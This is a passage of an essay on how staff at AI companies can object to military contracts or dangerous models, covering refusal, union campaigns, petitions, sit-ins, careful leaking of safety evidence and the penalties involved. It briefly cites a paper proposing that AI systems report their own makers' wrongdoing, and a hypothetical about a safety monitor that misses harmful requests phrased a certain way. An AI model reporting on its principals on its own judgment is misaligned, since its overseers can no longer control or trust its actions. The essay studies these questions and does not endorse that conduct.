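The other was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she already had doubts about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October with a letter urging her colleagues to "stay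 human".

Employees can use holiday as they like, but sick leave is for illness. Someone who is well and takes sick leave to avoid work she objects to is refusing in secret, whereas Liguori's resignation was entirely open. Secret refusal loses the main advantage of refusing, which is that the manager learns the reason.

Her complaint, unlike Coxon's, was about contracts Google had already signed, so people could judge it without accepting any forecast about superintelligence. They could still disagree with her, for instance because they think democracies need the best military technology available.

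Liguori also published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which Steinhorn says bans them for life from criticising the company. She criticised the company in public, which broke the rule she objected to. *'Nice face of the devil'* (Breese, 2026) describes what followed as a U-turn by Google on silencing former staff, and by December the company was looking at changing existing contracts. Her resignation seems to have made it easier for others to speak, although the Pentagon contract remained in place.

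### The demand for a right to refuse

Liguori had also taken part in a campaign for a union at DeepMind's London office. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted by 98% to seek recognition. Nolan makes clear that this vote covered only existing union members, not the whole staff. The members' demands included an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse to work on projects on moral grounds.

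Management rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through ACAS, Britain's workplace conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). At the start of December, the office's roughly 1,200 employees were still waiting to vote. The union needs only a simple majority of votes cast, because a change in the law in April removed the requirement that 40% of the workforce support it, as the British government announced in *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*.

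Even if the union wins recognition, it may not get staff a right to refuse work. Steinhorn reports that management says staff may bargain only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts and technologies they work on. British law partly supports that position, since compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more. Unite's own *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* also asks for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays". A right to refuse would therefore probably depend on Google's consent, or on how much the company fears losing researchers.

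Such a right would protect people who can't afford to resign. To make it workable, its drafters would have to define which tasks it covers and include an exception for emergencies, like the one in British abortion law. It could also make dissent easier for the company to ignore. Google could excuse every engineer who objects to a weapons project and give the work to people who don't, and the project would go ahead with nobody on it inclined to question it. The demand for an independent ethics body matters because such a body could object to the project itself.

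## Protesting openly: petitions, walkouts and sit-ins

A company can easily reassign a task that one engineer refuses, but hundreds of staff who object together are harder to ignore. People who want to change a decision therefore often start with a petition and, if it fails, consider a walkout, a strike or a sit-in. Most of these protests are legal, so they don't have to meet Rawls's three conditions. The publicity condition is still useful for judging them, because staff can hide their names or plans in a legal protest too.

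### Why act openly

Protesting openly lets other people respond. If staff post a letter claiming that a model failed a safety test, a colleague who ran the test can reply that the signatories misread the result. If staff secretly tamper with the model instead, nobody has the chance to correct them.

Openness is also evidence of sincerity, but only if people risk something by signing their names. Employees need little courage to sign a petition that their chief executive has also signed.

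The connection between openness and avoiding coercion is looser, since an open blockade is still coercive and an anonymous leaflet isn't. But protesters who explain themselves give managers a reason to change their minds, whereas managers who discover secret damage mainly learn that there may be more. Open protest can also rely mostly on pressure. "Cancel this project or forty of us leave on Friday" may be fair, because employees are free to leave, but it isn't an attempt to persuade.

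Rawls imagined protesters addressing a whole country, but employees may need to address only the people who can make the decision. If they want the board to delay a release, a signed letter to the directors is open enough, even if the public never sees it. If they want other staff to stop working on a project, those staff should be able to read the case against it and reply. If they want the government to act, they should give their reasons in public. In each case, they can say what they are doing and why without revealing company secrets such as test results.

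### Notice, masks and unsigned letters

Gandhi announced his most famous act of disobedience in advance. In March 1930 he wrote to the British viceroy that he would break the salt law unless the government met his demands, and then spent more than three weeks walking to the sea to do it. The government hesitated to arrest him, and by the time it did, in May, people across India were making illegal salt.

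If staff announce on Monday that they will occupy an office on Tuesday, the company can cancel their entry badges that evening. Requiring full notice would therefore rule out most sit-ins. Notice gives the company a last chance to negotiate and lets people avoid harm, but protesters can achieve both in other ways. They can invite negotiation by stating their demands and a deadline without saying what they will do afterwards. To prevent harm, staff who plan to stop work should warn whoever is responsible for shutting down a malfunctioning model, even if the warning makes the protest less effective.

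Anonymity has protected people from reprisals, but it has also helped people frighten others without having to answer for it. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and received threats. Yet several American states banned masks in public because members of the Ku Klux Klan wore them to terrorise people.

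That contrast suggests that unsigned letters are much easier to justify at work than masks. In October 2021, Google and Amazon employees published an unsigned letter in The Guardian against Project Nimbus, the two companies' cloud contract with Israel's government, and explained that they feared retaliation. Readers could still assess the argument, although they couldn't question the signers. If a trusted outsider checks that the signers work at the company and publishes only the number, nobody can inflate it. But a colleague who meets masked people in an office corridor can't tell whether they work there or what they intend to do.

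### Letters and petitions

Google's staff won the best-known victory by petition in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company removed this pledge in February 2025.

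Staff tried again when Google was negotiating the classified Pentagon contract over which two DeepMind researchers later resigned. By Monday 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter to Pichai, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

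The company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Sofia Liguori, who signed the letter and resigned that autumn, said managers had mostly answered concerns by encouraging staff to trust the leadership to sign good contracts, according to The Next Web. That is not a reasoned answer, and if the signers had later broken a rule in protest, they could fairly have said that they had tried a petition first.

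Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had also weakened the staff's position. Some of Google's competitors had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, so a company that gave in to its staff could expect similar treatment.

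Fewer people signed the letter, too. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that it eventually had about a thousand signatures. Google's parent company had roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 by 2026, so the share who signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.5%. The researcher said some staff had never heard of the letter because Google had communicated so little about the deal.

OpenAI's staff had more success earlier in 2026. The company's own Pentagon agreement provoked dissent among employees, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Outsiders can't tell how much of this was due to staff and how much to customers, but a company has more reason to listen to its staff when it is also losing business.

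In July 2026, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face became public, employees of several frontier AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and later reached 1,171. The signers said the world might need "the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. News organisations described the petition less cautiously, as a call for a slowdown, as in ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

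The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so this was not really a protest against their employers. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, adds that the organisers verified the signers' identities and that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the effort. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed it the same day, and other critics suspected the companies of using regulation to benefit themselves. That suspicion is reasonable, because an international brake could also protect whoever is ahead when it comes into force. But many signers had no obvious commercial motive, and a self-interested company can still support a good policy.

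John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Signing publicly addresses Muste's worry that people who object separately never learn how many others agree with them, since anyone can see the list of 1,171 names.

Staff who write letters like these normally break no law. They may breach company policy if they organise on internal systems or speak to reporters without permission. American labour law gives them little protection if they complain only about a danger to the public, as Crain explained. But California forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which may give an employee who petitions Congress more protection than one who petitions her boss.

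### Walkouts and strikes

On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees around the world walked out to protest the company's handling of sexual harassment. They wanted an employee representative on the board and an end to forced arbitration, which kept complaints out of court. A week later Google ended forced arbitration for harassment and assault claims, but staff never got the board seat.

A walkout of an hour or two does a software company very little harm. It mainly shows managers that people who signed a petition care enough to do something more visible. The Google walkout concerned working conditions, so American labour law probably protected it. A walkout purely over a danger to the public would lack that protection. The staff would then have to justify breaking an agreement with their employer, which is easy if the danger is serious and the absence is short.

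A strike puts far more pressure on the company, because the work stops until one side gives way. Dworkin's worry about blackmail applies here to some extent. But strikers withhold only their own labour, which the company has no claim on if they resign. People who block a building also stop colleagues who disagree with them from working.

AI staff have a particular reason for restraint because a very small number of them can be indispensable. If fifty top researchers stop work, they might force a decision that several thousand colleagues oppose. By Walzer's test of democratic aims, they would have a better case for striking to demand an independent inspection of the model, or the release of the results of a failed test to a regulator, than for striking until the company gave up frontier AI.

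The exception for emergencies also applies to strikes, so strikers should leave enough people at work to monitor models already in use. In Britain, the law protects a strike only if a ballot has approved it and the dispute is mainly about employment. DeepMind staff in London who went on strike purely over a military contract would probably not be protected.

### Occupying an office

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. They demanded that Google drop its Project Nimbus contract. After several hours, police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract and fired 28 people within two days and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption, while the organisers said some had only been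 standing nearby.

The protesters acted openly, injured nobody and waited for the police, so their act closely fits Rawls's definition, except that they targeted a company. They also met his second condition, because staff had been objecting to Nimbus for two and a half years. They met his third because two small sit-ins did not threaten the constitutional order.

Whether the protesters met the first condition depends on the evidence. They believed that Google was helping an army commit atrocities in Gaza. Anyone could examine the evidence about the war, but there was less about Google's part in it. Google said that Nimbus was not directed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, though Time magazine had reported four days earlier that Israel's defence ministry was a customer. A protester who had read both could reasonably think the company was hiding something, but could not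 say that its contribution to atrocities was clear.

The evidence against Microsoft was better. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. Microsoft opened an outside review on 15 August. On 26 August seven people, two of them employees, occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in Redmond, Washington, and streamed the protest online. Police arrested all seven. Microsoft fired the two employees, and then two others who had taken part in protests on its campus.

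In September Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of its services. This is weak evidence that the occupation worked, because the company's review had started before it and Smith publicly credited The Guardian's reporting. The earlier protests may have made the company quicker to investigate. The review also weakens the protesters' claim under Rawls's second condition, because the company was already looking into their complaint when the occupation began. They could answer that a review in May had found no evidence of harm, so they had little reason to trust another.

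In both cases the protesters probably trespassed, since an employee's right to be in a building ends when the company tells her to leave. Trespass is a minor offence compared with stealing files, and the public can see exactly what the protesters did.

An employee who wants to hold a sit-in over a dangerous model should choose a place like an executive's office, since an executive can usually work somewhere else, rather than a room from which engineers monitor a running model. She also needs a demand that the company could meet that week, such as "Give the failed test to the regulator." Passers-by can understand that demand, and if the company says the test never failed, they can ask to see it.

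### Which protests work

Most research on this subject is about governments, but *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) covers protests by staff at Google and Microsoft. Abdalla searched American newspapers and identified 153 actions up to March 2025 from 11,859 articles. Anonymous leaks to the media and mild internal protests such as petitions each made up 22% of these, and lawsuits 16%. The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell.

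Abdalla argues that protests now succeed less often, partly because companies punish activists more and sign contracts that they can't cancel in response to staff pressure. The cases at Google fit that explanation, but Abdalla did not measure how many protests succeeded in each period. Newspapers may also have lost interest in the subject. When Abdalla compared the list with another database of protests by technology workers, only about 40% of the actions appeared in both.

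Abdalla also had current and recent activists at the two companies compare 37 kinds of action. They looked at four at a time and picked the most and least effective and the most and least risky. They rated strikes and disruptive workplace protests as both the most effective forms of protest and the riskiest. Their rankings were very consistent, but only five people completed a full set of comparisons, and all had taken part in such actions. People in the same movement can easily share mistaken beliefs about what works.

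Abdalla concludes that technology workers need a "radical flank", a more disruptive group that makes moderates look reasonable, but acknowledges that the research on this is mixed. One experiment found that radical groups can increase support for moderate ones, while a study of violent flanks found that they brought more repression without necessarily hurting the movement. An AI company could respond to disruption by letting fewer staff see what its models do. This would harm safety because fewer people could notice a danger.

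These findings may understate what staff at frontier AI companies can do, because some of their researchers are much harder to replace than the average Google engineer. After researchers openly criticised a political group that opposed regulation, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give it another $25 million, Curi reports. Staff also say they helped persuade the company to back a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributes its positions to how fast its technology is advancing, and executives were also under political pressure. Each of these steps was small enough for a company to take without losing ground to its rivals, unlike stopping a training run.

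The most detailed figures come from Pinckney and Trilling's *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (2025). It covers a random sample of periods in which governments were weakening democracy, and records the actions of protest campaigns and of people in four "pillars of support", the groups whose cooperation a government depends on. Of the 293 tactics in the data, 57% were verbal or physical protest. Verbal protest by members of the pillars succeeded 33% of the time, while noncooperation, such as refusing to carry out orders, succeeded 67% of the time. When campaigners relied mainly on quiet outreach to a pillar, it moved towards supporting democracy about 39% of the time. When they relied mainly on public pressure, the results were worse than with no campaign.

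These are correlations. Officials may be more willing to disobey a government that is already losing, which would make noncooperation look more effective than it is. Changes of loyalty were also rare, so a few cases could shift the percentages a lot.

The comparison with AI companies is weakest on the law. An official who refuses to help rig an election can cite the constitution, but an engineer who refuses to train a model that is legal to build usually has only her own judgment of the danger. An AI company also has several competitors that will take over its work if its staff refuse, while a government has none. The personal risks are more similar, since many officials in these countries stood to lose their careers rather than go to prison.

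Part of the mechanism probably does carry over. Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (2026) describes how people who have hidden their doubts speak up once someone else goes first. After the law firm Perkins Coie resisted pressure from the Trump administration, for example, other firms sued as well. The result on quiet outreach suggests that worried staff should talk to undecided colleagues before they publish a letter. The result on noncooperation suggests that signers should also say what work they will decline if the company refuses their demands, provided enough of them mean it.

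## Disclosing evidence of danger without spreading hazardous information

An employee who hands over the results of a failed safety test lets others check the danger for themselves, whereas people who sign a petition ask others to trust their judgment. But the employee can't take the results back if she has misjudged them, and she may also pass on the knowledge that makes the model dangerous. She has to decide whether she may disclose anything without permission and, if so, how little she can disclose and to whom.

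### Snowden and the definition of civil disobedience

Much of the philosophical debate about leaking concerns Edward Snowden, who leaked files from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013 while working for one of its contractors. He left Hawaii for Hong Kong before the first stories appeared, then publicly identified himself as the source. The United States charged him under the Espionage Act of 1917, and he ended up in Russia.

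Scheuerman (2014), in *Civil disobedience for an age of total surveillance*, argued that Snowden met most of the traditional tests of civil disobedience. Snowden broke secrecy rules to expose surveillance, which makes his disobedience indirect. He gave up a job that reportedly paid $200,000 a year and sold nothing, which is good evidence of sincerity. He said he had checked every document to avoid harming people. Voters never had a chance to debate the programmes, because secret court rulings authorised them and part of their legal basis dated from 1979, long before computers made mass surveillance possible. Scheuerman thought even Snowden's flight was compatible with respect for law, because the Espionage Act is vague and Snowden had little hope of a fair trial.

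In *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden*, Brownlee (2016) replies that Snowden plainly failed two of Rawls's conditions, because he gave no fair notice and ran from the legal consequences. The prospect of an unfair trial might excuse his running, but it doesn't show that he was willing to accept the penalty. Brownlee blames the conditions rather than Snowden, and requires only that the breach of law be constrained and conscientious, and that it communicate opposition and a desire for lasting change. Snowden's act meets that definition of civil disobedience, and she also thinks he was right.

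In a discussion that Santa Clara University summarised, the ethicist DeCosse accepted that Snowden meant well and identified himself, but thought he had skipped the proper channels, used disproportionate means and fled. DeCosse concluded that Snowden was neither a civil disobedient nor a traitor.

They disagree partly about the facts. Scheuerman reports Snowden's claim that he told his bosses about his misgivings, while Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, writes that he did not try to raise them with his superiors. She doesn't hold this against him, because he knew what had happened to earlier NSA staff who had complained internally. One of them, Thomas Drake, complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and the intelligence committees in Congress, and years later gave unclassified documents to the press. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act but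 dropped those charges just before the trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

### Overruling a decision to keep something secret

*Candice Delmas's "A Duty to Resist"* (2018) gives another reason for not calling leaks civil disobedience. People who occupy an office are protesting a policy that stays in force until someone with authority changes it, whereas a leaker ends the secret herself. Delmas argues that because government whistleblowers "unilaterally undo state secrets", we should judge them by different standards.

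In *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, Boot (2019) uses the same contrast to explain what is wrong with leaking classified documents. In a democracy, elected officials decide what the state may keep secret, and citizens have an equal say in electing them. An official who publishes a secret on her own judgment gives herself more say than other citizens. Boot thinks this is a real wrong, and that a leak is justified only if the reasons for it outweigh that wrong.

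Delmas calls leaking "political vigilantism", meaning that the leaker violates state secrecy to challenge how the state uses its power. The leaker appears to usurp an authority that belongs to the public. Delmas considers three simpler explanations of why leaking is wrong and finds them inadequate. The leaker breaks a promise, but a promise to conceal a murder has little moral force. People call leakers disloyal, but some leak out of patriotism. Leaking may do harm, but careful editing of the material can prevent much of it.

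Delmas argues that a leak can still be right if it meets three conditions. The state must be hiding serious wrongdoing or a policy the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should try lawful means first, unless they would be useless, and should limit the harm by editing the documents and choosing recipients carefully.

Boot proposes similar conditions for a legal defence but gives them different weights. A leaker who had no good reason to think that disclosure would serve the public interest gets no defence. One who had good reason, but skipped other channels or was careless about harm, may get a lighter sentence. The leaker must have believed that disclosure would do more good than harm, and a reasonable person with her evidence must have been able to believe it too. Her motives can be mixed. Boot points out that the public needed the Watergate leaks even though resentment over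 a missed promotion may have played a part in them.

Eslami (2023), in *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, objects that one could just as well presume whistleblowing is right as presume it is wrong, and thinks both presumptions are mistaken. This is persuasive about whistleblowing in general, since nobody needs an excuse for telling a safety inspector about a blocked fire exit, but less persuasive about publishing a democratic government's classified files.

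### What carries over to a company's secrets

Executives can mark a safety report "confidential" without consulting voters. An employee who shows it to a regulator therefore doesn't overrule a democratic decision to keep it secret, and she may give elected officials facts they need to govern. Katyal argues that trade secrecy makes many algorithms hard to examine and that courts too often refuse to let defendants see the source code of software that produced evidence against them.

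The employee still has to justify breaking her promise of confidentiality and infringing the company's property rights, which rest on laws that a legislature passed. The government also directly protects some company secrets. If the company works on a classified military contract, for example, Boot's argument applies in full.

His complaint about taking a bigger say also applies when the information is dangerous. An employee who posts a model's weights online decides for everybody that they must live with whatever strangers do with the model. That would be wrong even if the company had no right to keep any secrets. It is also a bad case of the unilateralist's curse, because her colleagues can't undo it.

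When a company's claim to secrecy is weaker, warning people is easier to justify, but giving them dangerous material is not.

### True information that does harm

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the standard account of this problem. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The simplest kind is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because learning that something is possible can lead people to work on it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public and so shows an attacker which published papers to read.

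An employee can easily delete the technical data from a disclosure and still leave in other hazardous information. Suppose she writes that a model "found a simpler way to make" a named toxin. She has given no recipe, but she has told competent people that a simpler way exists and which toxin to study.

An employee who publishes model weights, working attack methods or dangerous biological detail fails any version of the harm condition. Even Delmas, who defends some covert lawbreaking, requires careful editing. Boot would allow only the information strictly necessary to reveal the wrongdoing, and nobody needs a model's weights to see that a company ignored a failed test. Once strangers have copied the weights, they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the employee would be helping to cause the disaster she wanted to prevent.

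Someone who is leaking because she thinks the model is too dangerous to release can't justify publishing the weights by arguing that independent researchers could then study the model and the public would no longer have to trust the company. That is a respectable argument for releasing models that are reasonably safe.

Attack methods need slightly different treatment, because the people who maintain the vulnerable software need the details to fix it. Security researchers usually tell them privately first. Google's Project Zero, for instance, normally gives them 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An employee could do the same, although her employer may be willing to make the report itself. She can't treat biological details this way, because no one can fix a weakness in the human immune system in 90 days.

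### Ellsberg and the four diplomatic volumes

Daniel Ellsberg helped write the Pentagon Papers, a top secret 47-volume history of American decisions about Vietnam. He had supported the war but turned against it after two years in Vietnam. Ellsberg mentions in *Daniel Ellsberg's Relations with Neil Sheehan, as Told in "Secrets"* that he had earlier tried to release the study through Congress. When official channels failed, he turned in March 1971 to Neil Sheehan, a reporter at The New York Times, but held back four volumes on peace negotiations to avoid interfering with diplomacy, according to Middle Tennessee State University. The Times began publishing on 13 June from a copy that Ellsberg had made with Anthony Russo, according to the National Archives.

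According to the University of Texas Press, which later published the four volumes, they covered thirteen major peace contacts and initiatives, and Ellsberg conceded that they were especially sensitive. He wanted Americans to learn how their governments had misled them about the war, and they could learn that from the other 43 volumes without reading about the private contacts through which the war might end.

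Ellsberg also had less control over the papers than he thought. The Intercept (2023) reports that Sheehan secretly copied them after promising Ellsberg he wouldn't, and told his editors that the source didn't know about the copying. Ellsberg's precaution was good because it didn't depend on Sheehan keeping his promise. An employee who gives a journalist everything and asks him to leave out the dangerous pages has to trust the journalist, his editors and the security of his office.

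The government said that publishing the Pentagon Papers endangered American troops, but Delmas notes that no evidence ever supported this. That offers little reassurance about AI leaks. The Pentagon study ended in 1968, so its military details were at least three years old when they were published, while a leaked test report may describe a model that millions of people are using today.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

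In 1979 The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had little scientific training and no access to classified documents. He worked out the design from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine sent material to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government asked the editors to remove the technical parts. They refused, and the government sued.

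Morland argued that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. He reasoned that if he could work out the design in a few months, the secret no longer protected anyone, and officials were mainly using it to avoid questions. This was a serious argument. During the case, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with bomb design details on the open shelves of a government library.

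Judge Robert Warren nevertheless blocked publication in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He saw no plausible reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The Progressive published the article in November.

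Warren was right about what the public needed. To show that secrecy was failing, Morland could have given the government time to remove weapons documents from open shelves and then reported that they had been there. His article also shows that harmless facts can become hazardous when combined, so an employee has to consider everything she discloses as a whole.

The lawsuit made matters worse by publicly confirming that Morland's account was largely correct and encouraging other people to reconstruct the design. A company that reacts angrily to a leak could likewise confirm its own secrets and encourage others to reconstruct them.

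The 1979 article isn't known to have helped any country build a bomb, but this is weak evidence that publishing details of AI dangers would be safe. A country needs an atomic bomb, rare materials and a large industry before it can build a hydrogen bomb. A small group with a laboratory might be able to use biological instructions, and anyone with enough computing power can run a stolen model.

### How to decide what to disclose

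If an employee has good evidence of a grave danger, and internal complaints have failed or would clearly be useless, they can work through six steps.

1. Write down the claim that someone else needs to check. "The company released the model on 3 May although it had failed the company's own safety test on 28 April" is a good claim. Two dates, a test result and the company's limit would prove it.
2. Separate the evidence of danger from the means of causing it. Scores, dates, decisions and broken promises are evidence. Weights, attack code, laboratory steps and the prompts that got a model to produce them are means. If a page contains both, she can describe it and tell an investigator where to find it.
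3. Choose the narrowest recipient who can act, and approach a wider one only if that fails or would take too long.
4. Redact. It is usually safer to write a short new document than to black out parts of a long one. In 2014 The New York Times published one of Snowden's documents with black boxes over some of the text, and readers found that they could copy the words underneath, including the name of an NSA employee.
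5. Have a competent person check the redaction. A lawyer may not know that the temperature in a laboratory note is the dangerous part. But showing the original to an outside biologist would itself be a leak, so the checker should be someone who already has permission to see it.
6. Keep a record of what she disclosed, to whom, when and why, and of what she left out. The record should not contain the hazardous material. It will help her correct a mistake, and lets others judge whether she was careful.

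The third step often decides how much she has to reveal.

| Recipient | What they can do | Why they may be the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessor | Judge the technical evidence, perhaps with access to the model already | Can't order the company to stop, and may have no right to receive the document |
| Regulator | Demand documents and sometimes impose penalties | May lack specialists, or any power over a danger that is legal |
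| Legislator | Question executives and change the law | May use the information for party advantage, and rarely has secure storage for technical files |
| Journalist | Check the story with other sources and put pressure on everyone above | Decides what to publish, and may not recognise a hazard |
| The public, directly | Vote, protest and stop buying the product | Includes everyone who might misuse the information |

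The table's order is only a rough guide. If the release is tomorrow, an assessor who can't show the result to anyone with authority is a poor choice. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar order for AI systems that report their own makers' wrongdoing. Reports would go to the company's compliance staff, then to an independent auditor and then to a regulator, and urgent reports could skip the compliance staff. The paper adopts a definition of whistleblowing in which the recipient must be able to put the wrong right, which is a sensible requirement for people too. Employees have another reason to choose an official recipient, because whistleblower statutes protect reports to authorities much more often than posts online.

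### A report with three findings

Suppose a safety tester has a 40-page report on a model that her company will release in three weeks. She has shown it to her manager and the safety committee, and neither gave her a reasoned answer. The report has three important findings.

The model exceeded the company's limit for help with cyberattacks. Two days later an executive raised the limit, and the company announced that the model had "passed every safety test". The tester can safely publish this finding if she leaves out which attacks the model was good at. The two limits, the score and the dates would show readers that the announcement was misleading without helping anyone carry out an attack. Even so, with three weeks left, she should take the finding to the regulator first and go to a journalist only if the regulator can't or won't act in time.

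The report also found that the monitoring system misses 30% of harmful requests when users phrase them in a certain way. She should give this finding only to the regulator, who needs to know the phrasing to check whether the company has fixed the fault. If a newspaper printed even the 30% figure alone, people would start looking for the phrasing. Once the company has fixed the fault, she has much less reason to keep the figure from the public.

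In a biology test, the model corrected a mistake that had kept trained testers from completing a dangerous procedure, and the company's report reproduces the whole exchange. No copy that includes the exchange, names the organism or describes the corrected step should leave the company, even to go to the regulator. The tester can tell the regulator that the model exceeded the company's limit in a biology test on 12 March, and give the report's reference number and the names of the specialists who scored the test. The regulator can then send someone qualified to read the original at the company. If she fears that the company will delete the report, she should tell the regulator and ask it to order the company to preserve it. She should not take a copy home, because that would put the exchange on a less secure computer.

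She should read the three disclosures together before sending any of them. If the report's title mentions the phrasing problem, for example, a journalist who quotes the title in a story about the first finding will reveal the second.

### Leaking in bulk

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 750,000 documents. She had reported a case of detention and possible torture by the Iraqi police, and her superior had told her to drop it. Her leak included a video of an American helicopter killing unarmed civilians in Baghdad, and casualty figures that the White House had denied having.

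The best defence of bulk leaking is that the wrongdoing may not be visible in any single document. Forty short delays to safety tests, for instance, can each look innocent until someone sees them together. A leaker who selects a few documents may also miss the important ones or, if she is angry, choose only the most damaging.

Nobody can check a bulk leak properly before releasing it. At one minute per document, a person working full time would need about six years to read 750,000 documents. Prosecutors said that the diplomatic cables Manning leaked identified people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence and might face violence or prison as a result. Delmas concludes that the failure to edit the cables weakens the justification for Manning's act but doesn't necessarily defeat it, because the public learned so much.

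That verdict is too generous to apply to an AI company, whose files may include attack code or biological test results. The harm from releasing one such file could outweigh the good from releasing all the others. An employee who has noticed a pattern can send a regulator a list of the relevant documents and dates, provided the titles are harmless, and the regulator can demand the documents from the company.

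### Leaking anonymously

Mark Felt, the FBI official known as "Deep Throat", helped The Washington Post investigate Watergate and stayed anonymous for more than 30 years. Delmas defends anonymity because whistleblowers risk damage to their careers, long prison sentences and harm to their families. An employee who would otherwise stay silent may speak if she can remain anonymous.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues instead, in *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?*, a chapter of his book *Secrets and Leaks*, that officials who leak must identify themselves so that others can assess their judgment. A leaker might be working for a rival or acting on a grudge. Boot's answer, that a useful disclosure is still useful if the motive was bad, works well when readers can judge the evidence without knowing who leaked it. For example, anyone can compare an authentic test result with the company's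 announcement. But if an anonymous person says only that "the culture is reckless", readers need to know who is speaking and how much that person saw.

Anonymity also makes it hard to ask follow-up questions, and it may put colleagues under suspicion. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, for example, felt they had to deny leaking to a news site. It is often best for the regulator or journalist to know who she is but keep her name from the public. They can then question her and check her position at the company, although she has to trust them to protect her.

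### Leaking selectively

Selective leaking does the least damage and is the easiest to justify. Snowden worked with journalists who edited his material before publishing it. Delmas calls the way he released it "quite exemplary", but one redaction failed, which shows that even experienced editors make mistakes.

The main objection is that a selective leaker can mislead people without forging anything. Our tester could publish the score that exceeded the limit and leave out a later test in which the model stayed below it. She should therefore disclose the strongest evidence against her claim, as long as it isn't hazardous, and say what kind of material she has left out and why. If she also gives the regulator the report's reference number, someone with authority can read all of it and check whether she chose fairly.

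## Counting the penalties and deciding whether they must be accepted

An employee who discloses a failed safety test as carefully as possible may still lose her job, and if she broke a law she may end up in court. Gandhi, King and Rawls all thought that people who openly break the law for reasons of conscience should be willing to accept the penalty. They were thinking of penalties imposed by courts, but most of the penalties an AI employee faces come from her employer.

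### What AI staff can lose

The usual position in the United States, as of December 2026, is roughly this:

| Act | What the company can do | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Sideline or dismiss her, unless a whistleblower law protects her complaint | Usually nothing |
| Refusal | Dismiss her | Usually nothing |
| Resignation | Sue if she breaks a promise not to criticise it | Award damages for breach of contract |
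| Open protest | Dismiss her, sometimes within days | Fine or briefly jail her for trespass |
| Disclosure | Dismiss her and sue | Award damages, or imprison her if she committed a trade-secret or computer crime |
| Covert slowdown | Dismiss her and perhaps sue | Award damages; prosecution is unlikely if she only worked slowly |
| Sabotage | Dismiss her and sue for the damage | Imprison her for up to ten years for deliberately damaging a computer system, or longer if someone is seriously hurt |

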